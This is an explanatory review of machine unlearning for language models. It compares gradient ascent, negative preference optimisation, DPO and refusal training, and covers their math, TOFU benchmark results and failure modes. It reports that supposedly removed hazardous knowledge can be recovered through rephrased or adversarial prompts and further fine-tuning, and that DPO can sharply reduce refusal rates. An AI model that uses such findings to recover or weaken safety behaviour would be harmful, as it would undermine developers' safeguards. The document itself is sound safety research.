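# Preference optimisation as an alternative to gradient ascent for removing unsafe behaviour from language models

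## What it means to remove unsafe behaviour from a trained model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on a huge body of writing and then on examples of good answers, but the trained model can usually do some things they don't want it to do, such as explain how to commit a crime or produce abuse on request. Machine unlearning is training meant to make a model act as if it had not learned certain data or behaviour. A model that no longer gives an answer may still be able to produce it, and much of the research on unlearning concerns how to tell whether a model has lost an ability or only stopped showing it.

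The most direct method, gradient ascent, trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely, but it often severely damages the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a replacement that borrows from preference optimisation, which trains models on comparisons between better and worse answers. The proposed loss, NPO, changes the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but the changes get smaller as the unwanted answer becomes rarer.

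### Probabilities, losses and fine-tuning

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

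p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose a cookery assistant sometimes insults people. Someone types "My sponge cake sank, why?" and the model gives the three tokens of "You are hopeless" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. The prediction loss on an answer is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, here about 2.3. The loss is close to zero for a near-certain answer and grows without limit as the answer becomes less likely.

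Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. This makes the answers in the examples more likely, along with similar answers to similar prompts. Teaching a model a habit from a few thousand examples depends on this effect on similar prompts.

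To remove the insults, a developer would assemble two sets of examples and keep a frozen copy of the model from before the training, called the reference model. The forget set pairs prompts with unwanted answers, such as the sunken cake with "You are hopeless". The retain set pairs ordinary cookery questions with ordinary answers, and is used to preserve the model's other behaviour. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) computes its loss from the ratio of the probability the new model gives an unwanted answer to the probability the reference model gives it. If the reference model gives the insult a probability of 0.1 and training brings the new model's figure down to 0.001, the ratio is 0.01.

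Zhang and colleagues define these sets more strictly. The forget set is part of the original training data, the retain set is the rest, and the ideal result is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. The cookery assistant does not fit this definition, because nobody knows which sentences in its training data made it rude. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) had already used a looser definition, in which the forget pairs represent a general concept such as harmfulness and need not come from the training data. The training must also affect prompts outside the forget set.

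### Three aims that share a name

The literature uses "unlearning" for at least three jobs, and the evidence that would settle one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

One job is to delete the influence of particular data, because a person has withdrawn consent or an author has objected. The right comparison is a model that never saw the data. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact criterion: the unlearning procedure must yield the same distribution over model weights as retraining without the data, which matching answers on a finite list of prompts do not establish. Retraining a large model is far too expensive, so researchers test unlearning on small cases. The best known is TOFU, a set of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, have it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them, and compare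 the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

Hazardous knowledge does not depend on any particular record. A fact about a pathogen may come from thousands of documents, so deleting a few of them changes little. The test of removal is whether anyone can still extract the knowledge by rephrasing the question, using adversarial prompts or training the model further. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three depths of removal: suppressing the output, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the data. They judge suppression good enough for copyrighted text under ordinary conditions, but regard true forgetting as the minimum for hazardous knowledge. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

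The last job is to stop unsafe behaviour, and the test is what the model does. A developer gives it harmful prompts that were not in the forget set, measures the share that get unsafe answers (the attack success rate), and checks that harmless prompts still get useful replies. There is no retrained model to compare with. The model may keep the underlying knowledge, and developers often want it to. For example, it is not a failure if a cookery assistant can still explain why "hopeless" is a rude thing to say.

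A model that refuses most dangerous requests can still know a great deal about the subject. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a released model's score as 90.3 on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge with possible uses in weapons. Experts in one earlier study got about 60 per cent on a subset of the questions. The same model scored 95.4 on BioTIER, a test of refusals. Meta left refused questions out of the knowledge score and tested the model with the safeguards of its Meta AI product in place, so the refusals do not come from the weights alone. Xu and colleagues argue that refusal alone does not establish removal. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting, but changed questions and strategic prompts produced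 different results.

If users can reach a model only through a chat window and cannot touch its weights, a method that reliably stops the unsafe behaviour gives a developer most of what they need, even if it leaves the underlying capability in place. The difference between stopping a behaviour and removing what produces it matters more when someone can fine-tune the model, because training can bring back whatever is still in the weights. It also matters when interpreting the research on NPO, because Zhang and colleagues developed the loss to delete the influence of data and tested it mainly on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Good results on that benchmark are a reason to try the loss on unsafe answers, but they don't show how well it will work on them.

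### Gradient ascent and the recipe of 2023

Gradient ascent takes ordinary fine-tuning and flips a sign. Where fine-tuning lowers the prediction loss, gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Written as something to minimise, its loss is

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

and each training step moves the weights in the direction that makes the forget-set answers less likely. For the cookery assistant, the probability of "You are hopeless" falls from 0.1 towards zero and its prediction loss climbs from 2.3 upwards.

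Gradient ascent probably does not run training backwards, although that is the usual justification for it. The reasoning is that the model learned the forget set by gradient descent on its loss, so ascending that loss should approximately undo the learning. But the model was trained on the forget-set examples at many different settings of its weights, mixed in with other data, and a few hundred steps of ascent from the final weights do not retrace that path. Shankar and colleagues conclude from the literature that gradient ascent starts a new trajectory and leaves the underlying representations largely intact. When the forget pairs were never in the training data, as in the looser setting of Yao and colleagues, there is no learning from those pairs to undo.

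Gradient ascent also has two practical difficulties. Its loss has no lower bound, so training keeps reducing the probability of the unwanted answer long after it has become negligible. This causes the breakdown that Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. The loss also doesn't specify what the model should say instead. Probability removed from "You are hopeless" has to go to other strings, and the loss doesn't penalise "You are useless" or a row of blanks.

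Yao and colleagues dealt with some of this by adding two terms. Their training minimises a weighted sum,

L = ε₁ L_forget + ε₂ L_random + ε₃ L_normal

where the three weights ε are settings that the developer chooses. L_forget is the gradient-ascent loss, which they computed on the tokens of the answer and not on those of the prompt. L_random is an ordinary prediction loss that trains the model to respond to each harmful prompt with an unrelated answer taken from the harmless data, so the sunken cake might get a sentence about the capital of France. L_normal applies to harmless prompts. It measures how far the new model's token probabilities have drifted from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they part. They found that this penalty preserved normal performance better than plain further training on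 harmless answers did.

The forget set and the retain set should have the same format. If the forget set consists of questions and answers and the retain set of book text, the model can learn to choose its output from the format alone. The loss on the forget set is a poor guide to progress. In a trial of gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, that loss had passed 60 after about 200 batches, but the model kept answering harmful prompts until about 1,000 batches. This is probably because the loss measures one particular wording, and a model can be harmful in many other ways.

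The full recipe cut the share of harmful answers from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, from 51.5 per cent to 3 per cent on 200 harmful prompts that were not used in training. A classifier trained on the dataset that supplied the forget examples judged the answers. But the answers that replaced the harmful ones were mostly whitespace or nonsense, and more than 80 per cent of the generated text was a single character repeated. Yao and colleagues regarded that as acceptable because they assumed that a developer has only bad examples, collected cheaply from user reports or from testers who try to provoke the model, and so cannot show the model what a good answer looks like.

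This method has since been superseded, but it was influential. When Yao and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2024, they noted that many later studies were using it as a baseline. Later work has kept the general plan of pushing the model away from the bad answer, pulling it towards another answer and leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged, but has replaced some of the components. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) kept the gradient ascent and replaced the random answer with a refusal, "I cannot assist with this". Zhang and colleagues replaced the gradient ascent itself.

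### Refusals, preferences and images

Refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on prompts paired with correct answers, where the correct answer to each harmful prompt is a refusal. It does not directly lower the probability of harmful answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes such safety training as teaching a model when to use a capability, and unlearning as removing the capability whatever the context. This distinction is sound as a description of aims, but it is less clear that it holds for the losses used in training. Gradient ascent and NPO both lower the probability of an answer given a prompt, and a model can achieve this by responding differently to that kind of prompt while keeping the capability.

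Preference data consists of prompts, two answers to each, and a judge's choice between them. For a question about a sunken cake, the answers might be "You probably opened the oven too early" and "You are hopeless". Developers have long used this data in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where they train a separate model to predict the judge's preferences and then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer, so it needs only the rejected one, here the insult.

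A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text. In the usual design, as Chakraborty and colleagues describe it, an image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, a connecting module converts these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model generates the answer from the result and the typed prompt. A harmful request can therefore arrive as a picture of text, or be split between picture and prompt. Since everything passes through the language model, unlearning on text alone could plausibly cover images too. The same may be true for systems that accept speech.

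### What a practitioner has to settle, and on what evidence

Anyone using these methods has to choose a loss, which determines whether they supply good answers as well as bad ones. They also have to find out whether training on one kind of input changes the model's responses to others, and whether the unsafe behaviour returns when someone fine-tunes the model again, perhaps for a harmless purpose.

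The available answers come from research on open models, often with only a few billion parameters. No major laboratory appears to have stated in 2025 or 2026 that it trained a released model with gradient ascent, NPO or a similar unlearning loss. The safeguards they describe are different. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that companies currently limit access through refusal training and classifiers. It also presents an experimental way to confine hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a network, which Anthropic has not applied to any production model. OpenAI wrote, in a passage quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), that it had filtered harmful content out of the pretraining data of its open-weight model. Laboratories could still be using unlearning losses without disclosing it. Meta withholds the full list of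 its safeguards to avoid weakening them, and a researcher told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such choices.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), a study of the open Gemma 3 models and Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried NPO as a baseline because it had performed well elsewhere. The researchers could not get it to work well on their benchmarks after much tuning, and left it out of their results. They give no figures, and they used the variant without a retain set (harmless examples used to preserve the model's other behaviour), so the failure is weak evidence against NPO with a retain set. Still, it suggests that NPO's success in one laboratory's setting may not carry over easily to another's.

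## Why gradient ascent ruins models and how a preference loss slows the damage

Zhang and colleagues took a model that had learned TOFU's 200 invented authors and used gradient ascent, without retain data or replacement answers, to try to make it forget ten of them. The model briefly came to resemble one that had never seen those ten authors, but the resemblance then faded. Its general ability quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. This sudden loss of general ability is called catastrophic collapse. Zhang and colleagues trace it to gradient ascent continually lowering the probability of answers that are already improbable, and they show the effect in a model far simpler than a language model.

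### A push that never weakens

A linear classifier assigns an input x to one of K classes. It holds a list of weights θₖ for each class, computes the score θₖ · x, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The last step of a language model works the same way, with tokens in place of classes. Suppose the classifier should stop assigning class l to x. Gradient ascent minimises log p_l, and the gradient of that quantity with respect to θ_l is

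(1 − p_l) x

Ordinary training on the same example uses the same expression with the sign reversed, so p_l rises towards 1, the factor in brackets shrinks to zero, and training settles. Under gradient ascent p_l falls towards zero, so the factor rises towards 1 and stays there. Each step pushes down an answer that the model would give once in a million attempts about twice as hard as one that it gives half the time. With a step size of η, each step lowers the score of class l by about η times the squared length of x, for as long as training runs.

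The damage spreads because inputs overlap. Let η be 0.1, let x have length 1, and take a harmless input x′ whose dot product with x is 0.05. Each step lowers the score of class l on x′ by only 0.005. After 1,000 steps the score has fallen by 5, and the odds of class l on x′ have dropped by a factor of at least 150, even if l is the right answer there. Almost all of those steps were unnecessary, because class l had become improbable on x long before.

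*Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to networks with several layers. It shows that the gradient at the output scores stays away from zero as gradient ascent proceeds, and that the scores grow without limit as the loss does. As a result, either the final layer's weights also grow without limit, or the gradients reach arbitrarily large values at some steps. The proof covers pure gradient ascent in feedforward layers. In the paper's experiments, the weights still grew excessively under gradient difference, which adds ordinary training on a retain set. The attention layers were much less affected.

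*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects in Llama-2-7B as it was trained to forget 5 per cent of TOFU. At each step, the paper takes the dot product of the gradients of the unlearning loss and of the prediction loss on some other data, which estimates how much the step helps or harms the model on that data. The harm on data that the model should have retained followed the same course as the forgetting and was about as large. Most of it came between steps 20 and 40 of a run of about 60. After that, the effect shrank almost everywhere except in the output layer, so the constant push in the linear example does not exactly describe a deep network.

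They blame a factor of 1/p in the gradient, which comes from differentiating log p and grows very large as a token's probability p falls. This claim agrees with the one about the linear classifier at the output scores, although it looks stronger. The derivative of p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), so the small p cancels the large 1/p and leaves 1 − p. The push on the score therefore stays bounded but doesn't fade as p falls.

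Gradient ascent can still be useful in small amounts. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single step can successfully unlearn a training example in linear predictors and small two-layer networks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that the gain in forgetting can outweigh the damage when the amount of unlearning is well controlled. An obvious remedy is therefore to stop early.

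It is hard to know when to stop gradient ascent. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tried many settings of it on small image classifiers, with and without training on retained images, and most runs either changed almost nothing or broke the model. In some runs the model forgot ten randomly chosen images without much damage, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. Different examples also need different amounts of training, so a single stopping time is too early for some and too late for others.

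A developer removing unsafe behaviour is somewhat better off than one deleting data, because they can test the model during training without a retrained model for comparison. But the period when harmful answers have stopped and the model still works may be short, or may not exist. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that general ability under gradient ascent collapsed within tens of steps in its Llama-3 models, while Yao and colleagues needed about 1,000 batches to stop OPT-1.3B from answering harmful prompts. The models and settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is no reason to expect that harmful answers will always stop before the model breaks.

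### From a preference loss to NPO

DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one. Write r_w for the preferred answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and r for the same ratio for the rejected answer. The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) × average of log σ(β log r_w − β log r)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting that the developer chooses. The loss falls as r_w grows relative to r.

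A forget set contains only answers to reject. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the term with r_w, which amounts to assuming that the probability of some unnamed good answer hasn't changed. Since −log σ(−t) equals log(1 + eᵗ), what remains is (1/β) log(1 + r^β). They double it and get the NPO loss:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)

At the start of training r is 1 and the loss is (2/β) log 2, or about 13.9 when β is 0.1. As the unwanted answer becomes less likely, r goes to zero and so does the loss, which cannot go any lower. The gradient-ascent loss, log p, has no such floor. But a floor is not a stopping point, because the NPO loss reaches zero only if the probability of the answer does, and training can always lower that probability a little more. The gradient shows what has really changed. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of log r is just the gradient of log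 p, and the chain rule gives

gradient of L_NPO = average of [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] × gradient of log p

The gradient of log p is the one that gradient ascent uses. NPO multiplies it by a weight that depends on how far the answer has already fallen. The weight is 1 at the start, which is the reason for doubling the loss, and it goes to zero with r. The following values come straight from the formula, using natural logarithms:

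| Fall in the answer's log-probability | NPO, β = 0.01 | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.00009 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.013 | below 10⁻²¹ | 1 |

The smaller β is, the longer NPO behaves like gradient ascent, and the two coincide in the limit as β approaches zero. When β is close to zero, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, and the loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log r. The first term does not depend on the model being trained, and log r differs from log p only by a constant, so the gradient is the same as in gradient ascent. The floor also disappears in this limit, because the loss's starting value, (2/β) log 2, grows without bound, and so does the distance the loss can fall.

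At β = 0.1, a common choice, the weight falls rather slowly for short answers. Suppose the cookery assistant gives "You are hopeless" a probability of 0.1. By the time the log-probability has dropped by 10, users would see the insult about once in 220,000 replies, but the NPO weight is still 54 per cent of its full value. For a 100-token answer, the same drop averages 0.1 per token, which makes each token only about 10 per cent less likely, so the weight nearly halves before the model's wording has changed much.

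Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, criticise NPO on related grounds. The loss rewards distance from the reference model whether or not an answer needs further unlearning, so NPO can devote too much of the training to answers that are easy to unlearn and too little to harder ones. They also find that the weight does little to restrain early training, as expected given that it starts at 1. Their variant of NPO drops the reference model.

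### What the divergence theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues prove how much difference the weight makes in a simple case. The model is a logistic regression, which classifies inputs into two classes using a single layer of weights. There are n examples to forget, no more than the number of input dimensions. The inputs have lengths between fixed limits and are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is at most a constant divided by n. The starting weights are bounded as well, and training uses plain gradient descent with step size η, which must be at most 1 for the NPO result. The theorem measures the distance from the starting model by how much the scores on the forget inputs have changed. After t steps that distance lies

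- for gradient ascent, between C₁ηt/√n and C₂ηt/√n;
- for NPO, between C₁√n log(C₂ηt/n + 1) and C₁√n log(C₃ηt/n + 1).

The constants C are positive and differ between the two results, and those for NPO also depend on β. Gradient ascent moves the model in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it in proportion to the logarithm of that number, which is why Zhang and colleagues call NPO's divergence exponentially slower.

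The logarithm comes from the weight, which is roughly 2r^β once r is small. The weight therefore shrinks exponentially as the log-probability falls, and each further unit of decline takes longer than the one before. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer's log-probability falls by 0.1 per step at a weight of 1, as in gradient ascent. Gradient ascent then lowers it by 10 in 100 steps, by 100 in 1,000 and by 1,000 in 10,000. Integrating the NPO weight gives falls of about 8, 29 and 53 over the same numbers of steps. The gap between the methods starts small and widens, so the theorem matters most for long runs or large steps.

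Both NPO bounds grow with t, so the theorem also shows that NPO slows the divergence but puts no limit on how far the model eventually moves.

Zhang and colleagues checked the prediction on a slightly larger artificial problem, with 200 points to forget and 1,000 to retain. They trained only the last layer of the network. Over 2,000 steps, gradient ascent moved further and further from the retrained model on the retained points, even with a retain loss added. NPO and DPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off. When they lowered β, NPO's path came closer to gradient ascent's.

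Applying the theorem to large language models requires several unproved steps. It covers only scores on the forget inputs, not grammar, arithmetic or anything else that the model should keep. Its near-orthogonal inputs barely interfere with each other, whereas prompts to a language model share vocabulary, syntax and most of the network. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show in another logistic regression that, when examples to forget and examples to keep are correlated, gradient ascent combined with retain training can move away from the retrained model from the start, so doing nothing would be better. Slowing this process would not correct its direction. Their result is less worrying for removing unsafe behaviour than for deleting data, because a developer who wants the insults gone doesn't mind ending up far from a retrained model. The correlation is still a problem, since a harmful request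 and a harmless one can differ by a word.

The theorem relies on smaller gradients producing smaller steps, as they do in plain gradient descent. But researchers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by a running average of its past size. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) shows that AdamW without its running averages and weight decay uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by the same fixed amount. If NPO's weight on each example shrank equally for all examples, this simplified optimiser would cancel the reduction completely. With real AdamW, a gradient that has shrunk since the start of a short run probably still gives smaller steps, because the running averages include the earlier, larger gradients. NPO's weighting can also shift the update from answers whose probability has already fallen to answers whose probability hasn't, and from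 the forget loss to the retain loss. These effects may explain much of NPO's success in practice, but the proof relies on a different mechanism.

Later theory and experiments leave the size of the advantage less certain. *IMU* (2025) derives a general bound on how far weighted forms of gradient ascent drift, but states that it does not establish a strict ordering between gradient ascent and NPO. In one of its experiments, NPO quickly reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 2.37 per cent and held it there, while the model's utility kept falling, from 92.01 to 85.89 per cent.

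Like gradient ascent, NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted text, and it approaches gradient ascent as β approaches zero. But the NPO loss has a lower bound, while log p, which gradient ascent minimises, does not. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) therefore goes too far in describing NPO in general as a kind of gradient ascent, with the same uncontrolled optimisation and severe loss of utility.

The opposite complaint is that NPO's push fades too soon. Yin and colleagues compared 14 unlearning methods on TOFU, using three sizes of Llama-3. At the least certain position in each answer, they measured how far the model still favoured the original token over its strongest competitor. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and size, the unlearned model favoured the original token more than a model that had never seen the data did. The one exception was a gradient-difference run that had destroyed the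 model's general ability. The fading push plausibly explains why NPO leaves this extra preference in place, but it can't be the whole explanation, because methods whose push doesn't fade in this way ended up in the same range.

### The TOFU results of 2024

Zhang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, which is tuned for conversation. Each invented author comes with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4, and the three standard tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent of the data). Unlearning ran for ten passes through the forget set, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

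Zhang and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained one using questions about the forgotten authors. For each question and each model, they divide the average length-adjusted probability of five wrong answers by the length-adjusted probability of a paraphrased right answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the two models' sets of ratios. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both sets came from the same distribution. A higher p-value is therefore better, and they count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. They measure general ability, which they call model utility, by combining nine scores on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world.

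| Share of authors to forget | Methods with a p-value above 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Three versions of NPO, with near-perfect scores, and some of the older methods |
| 5 per cent | Only versions of NPO |
| 10 per cent | NPO with a retain loss, the only method to pass while largely keeping its utility; no older method passed |
| 20 and 30 per cent | Only NPO with a retain loss |
| 50 per cent | None at the standard settings, where NPO with a retain loss scored about 0.001; it passed after an adjustment of the retain-loss weight |
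| 90 per cent | NPO with a retain loss, again with an adjusted weight |

The older methods included gradient ascent with and without protection for the retain set, training on "I don't know" answers, and DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. In the 1 per cent task, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then declined sharply. In the larger tasks, its score peaked below 0.05 and then fell to a tiny fraction of that. NPO levelled off after several passes and stayed there.

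Zhang and colleagues plotted every method at its highest forgetting score, a point that a developer could not identify without a retrained model. Gradient ascent failed at 5 and 10 per cent even under these favourable conditions. This is the paper's best evidence that NPO does more than delay the same failure.

A high p-value doesn't show that two models are the same, and a test with fewer questions is less likely to detect a difference. The 1 per cent task has only 40 questions, compared with 200 for the 5 per cent task, which may partly explain why some older methods passed it. The differences at 5 per cent and above are harder to dismiss.

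A more basic limitation is that TOFU tests whether a model forgets facts, not whether it loses unsafe behaviour. The model learned these facts in five passes of fine-tuning shortly before the researchers tried to remove them, whereas a tendency to insult people or help with crimes doesn't come from a single, recent stage of training. TOFU also rewards plausible made-up answers, because a model that has never heard of an invented author tends to give them. NPO with a retain loss did produce fluent, wrong answers in the style of the right ones. But when someone asks how to make a poison, or how much of a drug is safe to take, such an answer may be worse than a refusal.

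For the same reason, DPO's poor results on TOFU are weak evidence of its value for safety. Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train models to reply "I don't know", which a model never trained on the data would not usually do. They accept that such replies may be tolerable if the only aim is to prevent undesirable content. A developer would have more reason to worry that the DPO models also gave such replies to common-sense questions, since refusing harmless requests is a fault whether the aim is to forget data or to prevent undesirable content.

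### Where negative-only training leads

NPO lowers the probability of one answer without naming another, so it isn't obvious that training has any consistent destination. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, a revised version of a paper first posted in December 2025, looked for one by working backwards. They trained a model to the end, recorded its answers to a set of held-out prompts, and called these answers endpoints. Then they returned to earlier saved copies of the model and asked whether the next training step would have made the endpoints more likely. Their score is a dot product of gradients,

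δ = (gradient of the prediction loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of the training loss)

δ is positive when a small step on the training loss also lowers the prediction loss on the final answers, meaning the model is moving towards them, and negative when the model is moving away. To check the approximation, the researchers took actual single steps with two other training methods and found an almost perfect correlation between δ and the measured change.

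They applied this to NPO with Llama-3.2 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, on forgetting 5 per cent of TOFU, with β at 0.1 and no retain loss. Training took 70 steps, and they computed the score every 10 steps, using rephrased versions of the forget prompts. The score was positive at every checkpoint in both models. NPO's updates kept moving the models towards the same replacement answers, although nothing in the training data specified them.

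Some of this follows from the design, because the endpoints are answers to which the finished model assigns high probability, so training must have moved towards them on balance. The informative result is that it did so steadily throughout. Two reinforcement-learning methods in the same study, PPO and GRPO, failed this test, with total scores that mostly stayed close to zero. However, the score does not measure the quality of the final answers, and a model steadily moving towards producing gibberish could also have a positive score.

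In the 3-billion-parameter model, the alignment between the NPO gradient and the endpoint gradient also weakened towards zero during the run. Wang, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction might not stay steady with longer training.

The finding about NPO does not carry over to the negative half of a loss that also trains on preferred answers. In DPO, on prompts like those used in training, the positive half of the loss, which raises the probability of the preferred answer, drove the model towards its endpoints. The negative half, which lowers the probability of the rejected answer, had no clear effect of that kind. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive half had more influence at first and the negative half had more later. Removing the negative half early in training, or the positive half late, made the model's answers worse in head-to-head comparisons.

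The linear classifier suggests that NPO alone is likely to shift probability towards the model's next most likely responses. When gradient ascent lowers the score of one class, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain most. NPO scales the same gradient without changing which alternatives it favours. If the cookery assistant's second choice after "You are hopeless" is "You are useless", a forget set that contains only the first insult may lead it to produce the second instead.

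## Choosing between paired, negative-only and combined losses

NPO lowers the probability of an unwanted answer, and what replaces it depends on which other answers were already likely. A developer who can write a better answer can also train on that answer alone, train on the contrast between it and the unwanted one, or add a term for it to NPO. Papers on unlearning call several of these methods "preference optimisation", so readers often can't tell from a method's name which loss it uses.

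### Three procedures with one name

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of invented authors, tested a baseline named Preference Optimization. It minimises

L = L(retain set) + L(forget-set questions, answered with "I don't know")

Both terms are ordinary prediction losses, and the "I don't know" answers come from a list of 100 phrasings. The loss does not compare two answers or directly lower the probability of the original one, so this baseline is refusal training with a retain set. Maini and colleagues describe the method as inspired by DPO. They also tried DPO itself, but found it unstable and hard to optimise.

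Later papers use the label "PO" inconsistently. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) applies it to training on stock refusals such as "I'm not well-versed in that subject". *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) credits Maini and colleagues with a baseline that uses DPO to teach the response "I don't know". Zhang and colleagues tested the two methods as separate baselines. A poor score for "PO" may therefore be evidence against either refusal training or DPO, and readers have to check the paper's formula to know which.

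DPO needs both a refusal and a harmful answer for every prompt, NPO needs only the harmful answer, and refusal training needs only the refusal. Refusal training makes the harmful answer less likely only because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

### How DPO can make refusals rarer

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of a refusal, the preferred answer, by 5 and that of the harmful answer by 50. The difference is 45, which β scales down to 4.5, so the loss falls from log 2, or 0.69, at the start of training to −log σ(4.5), or about 0.01. (Both loss figures leave out the constant factor 1/β.) The loss is now close to zero, even though the refusal is about 150 times less likely than before.

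More training would do little to repair this. DPO scales its gradient by a factor that has fallen nearly 98 per cent, from 0.5 at the start to σ(−4.5), or about 0.011.

A fall like this can be harmless, because the log-probability measures only one exact wording. A model that switches from "I can't help with that" to "I'm not able to help with that" still refuses. The danger depends on which responses gain the lost probability, and the DPO loss has no term that controls this.

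Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement. They first looked for it in the simplest case they could construct, using DPO to train small open models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each answer was one token long. The probability of the preferred token fell in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped at worst from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

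The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It takes the dot product of its internal state with a vector for each token, and training on a pair moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they have in common. Imagine vectors with only two coordinates, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, −1), and a step in that direction changes the scores as follows:

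- "Never" falls by 1.24;
- "No" falls by 0.2;
- "Yes" rises by 0.2.

The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened by 1.04, as DPO requires, but "Yes" has risen relative to both. Vectors in real models have far more coordinates. Razin and colleagues prove that dot products of this kind determine the fall in a simplified model, which treats the internal states as freely adjustable.

For longer answers they derive a similarity score. Add up the model's internal states over all the tokens of the preferred answer to get S₊, do the same for the rejected answer to get S₋, and compute

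CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, and it should predict a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The researchers tested this by training models on groups of 512 answer pairs from a general preference dataset, taken from five levels of the score. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. Earlier work had suggested the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other as a warning sign, but this number did not usefully predict the fall.

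Their most worrying safety result came when they tried to strengthen refusals in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful prompts. For each prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, the model being trained generated two answers, and a judge model classified each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a separate reward model broke ties. Because the models refused so often, more than 70 per cent of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent in Gemma and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent in Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training didn't also aim to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops.

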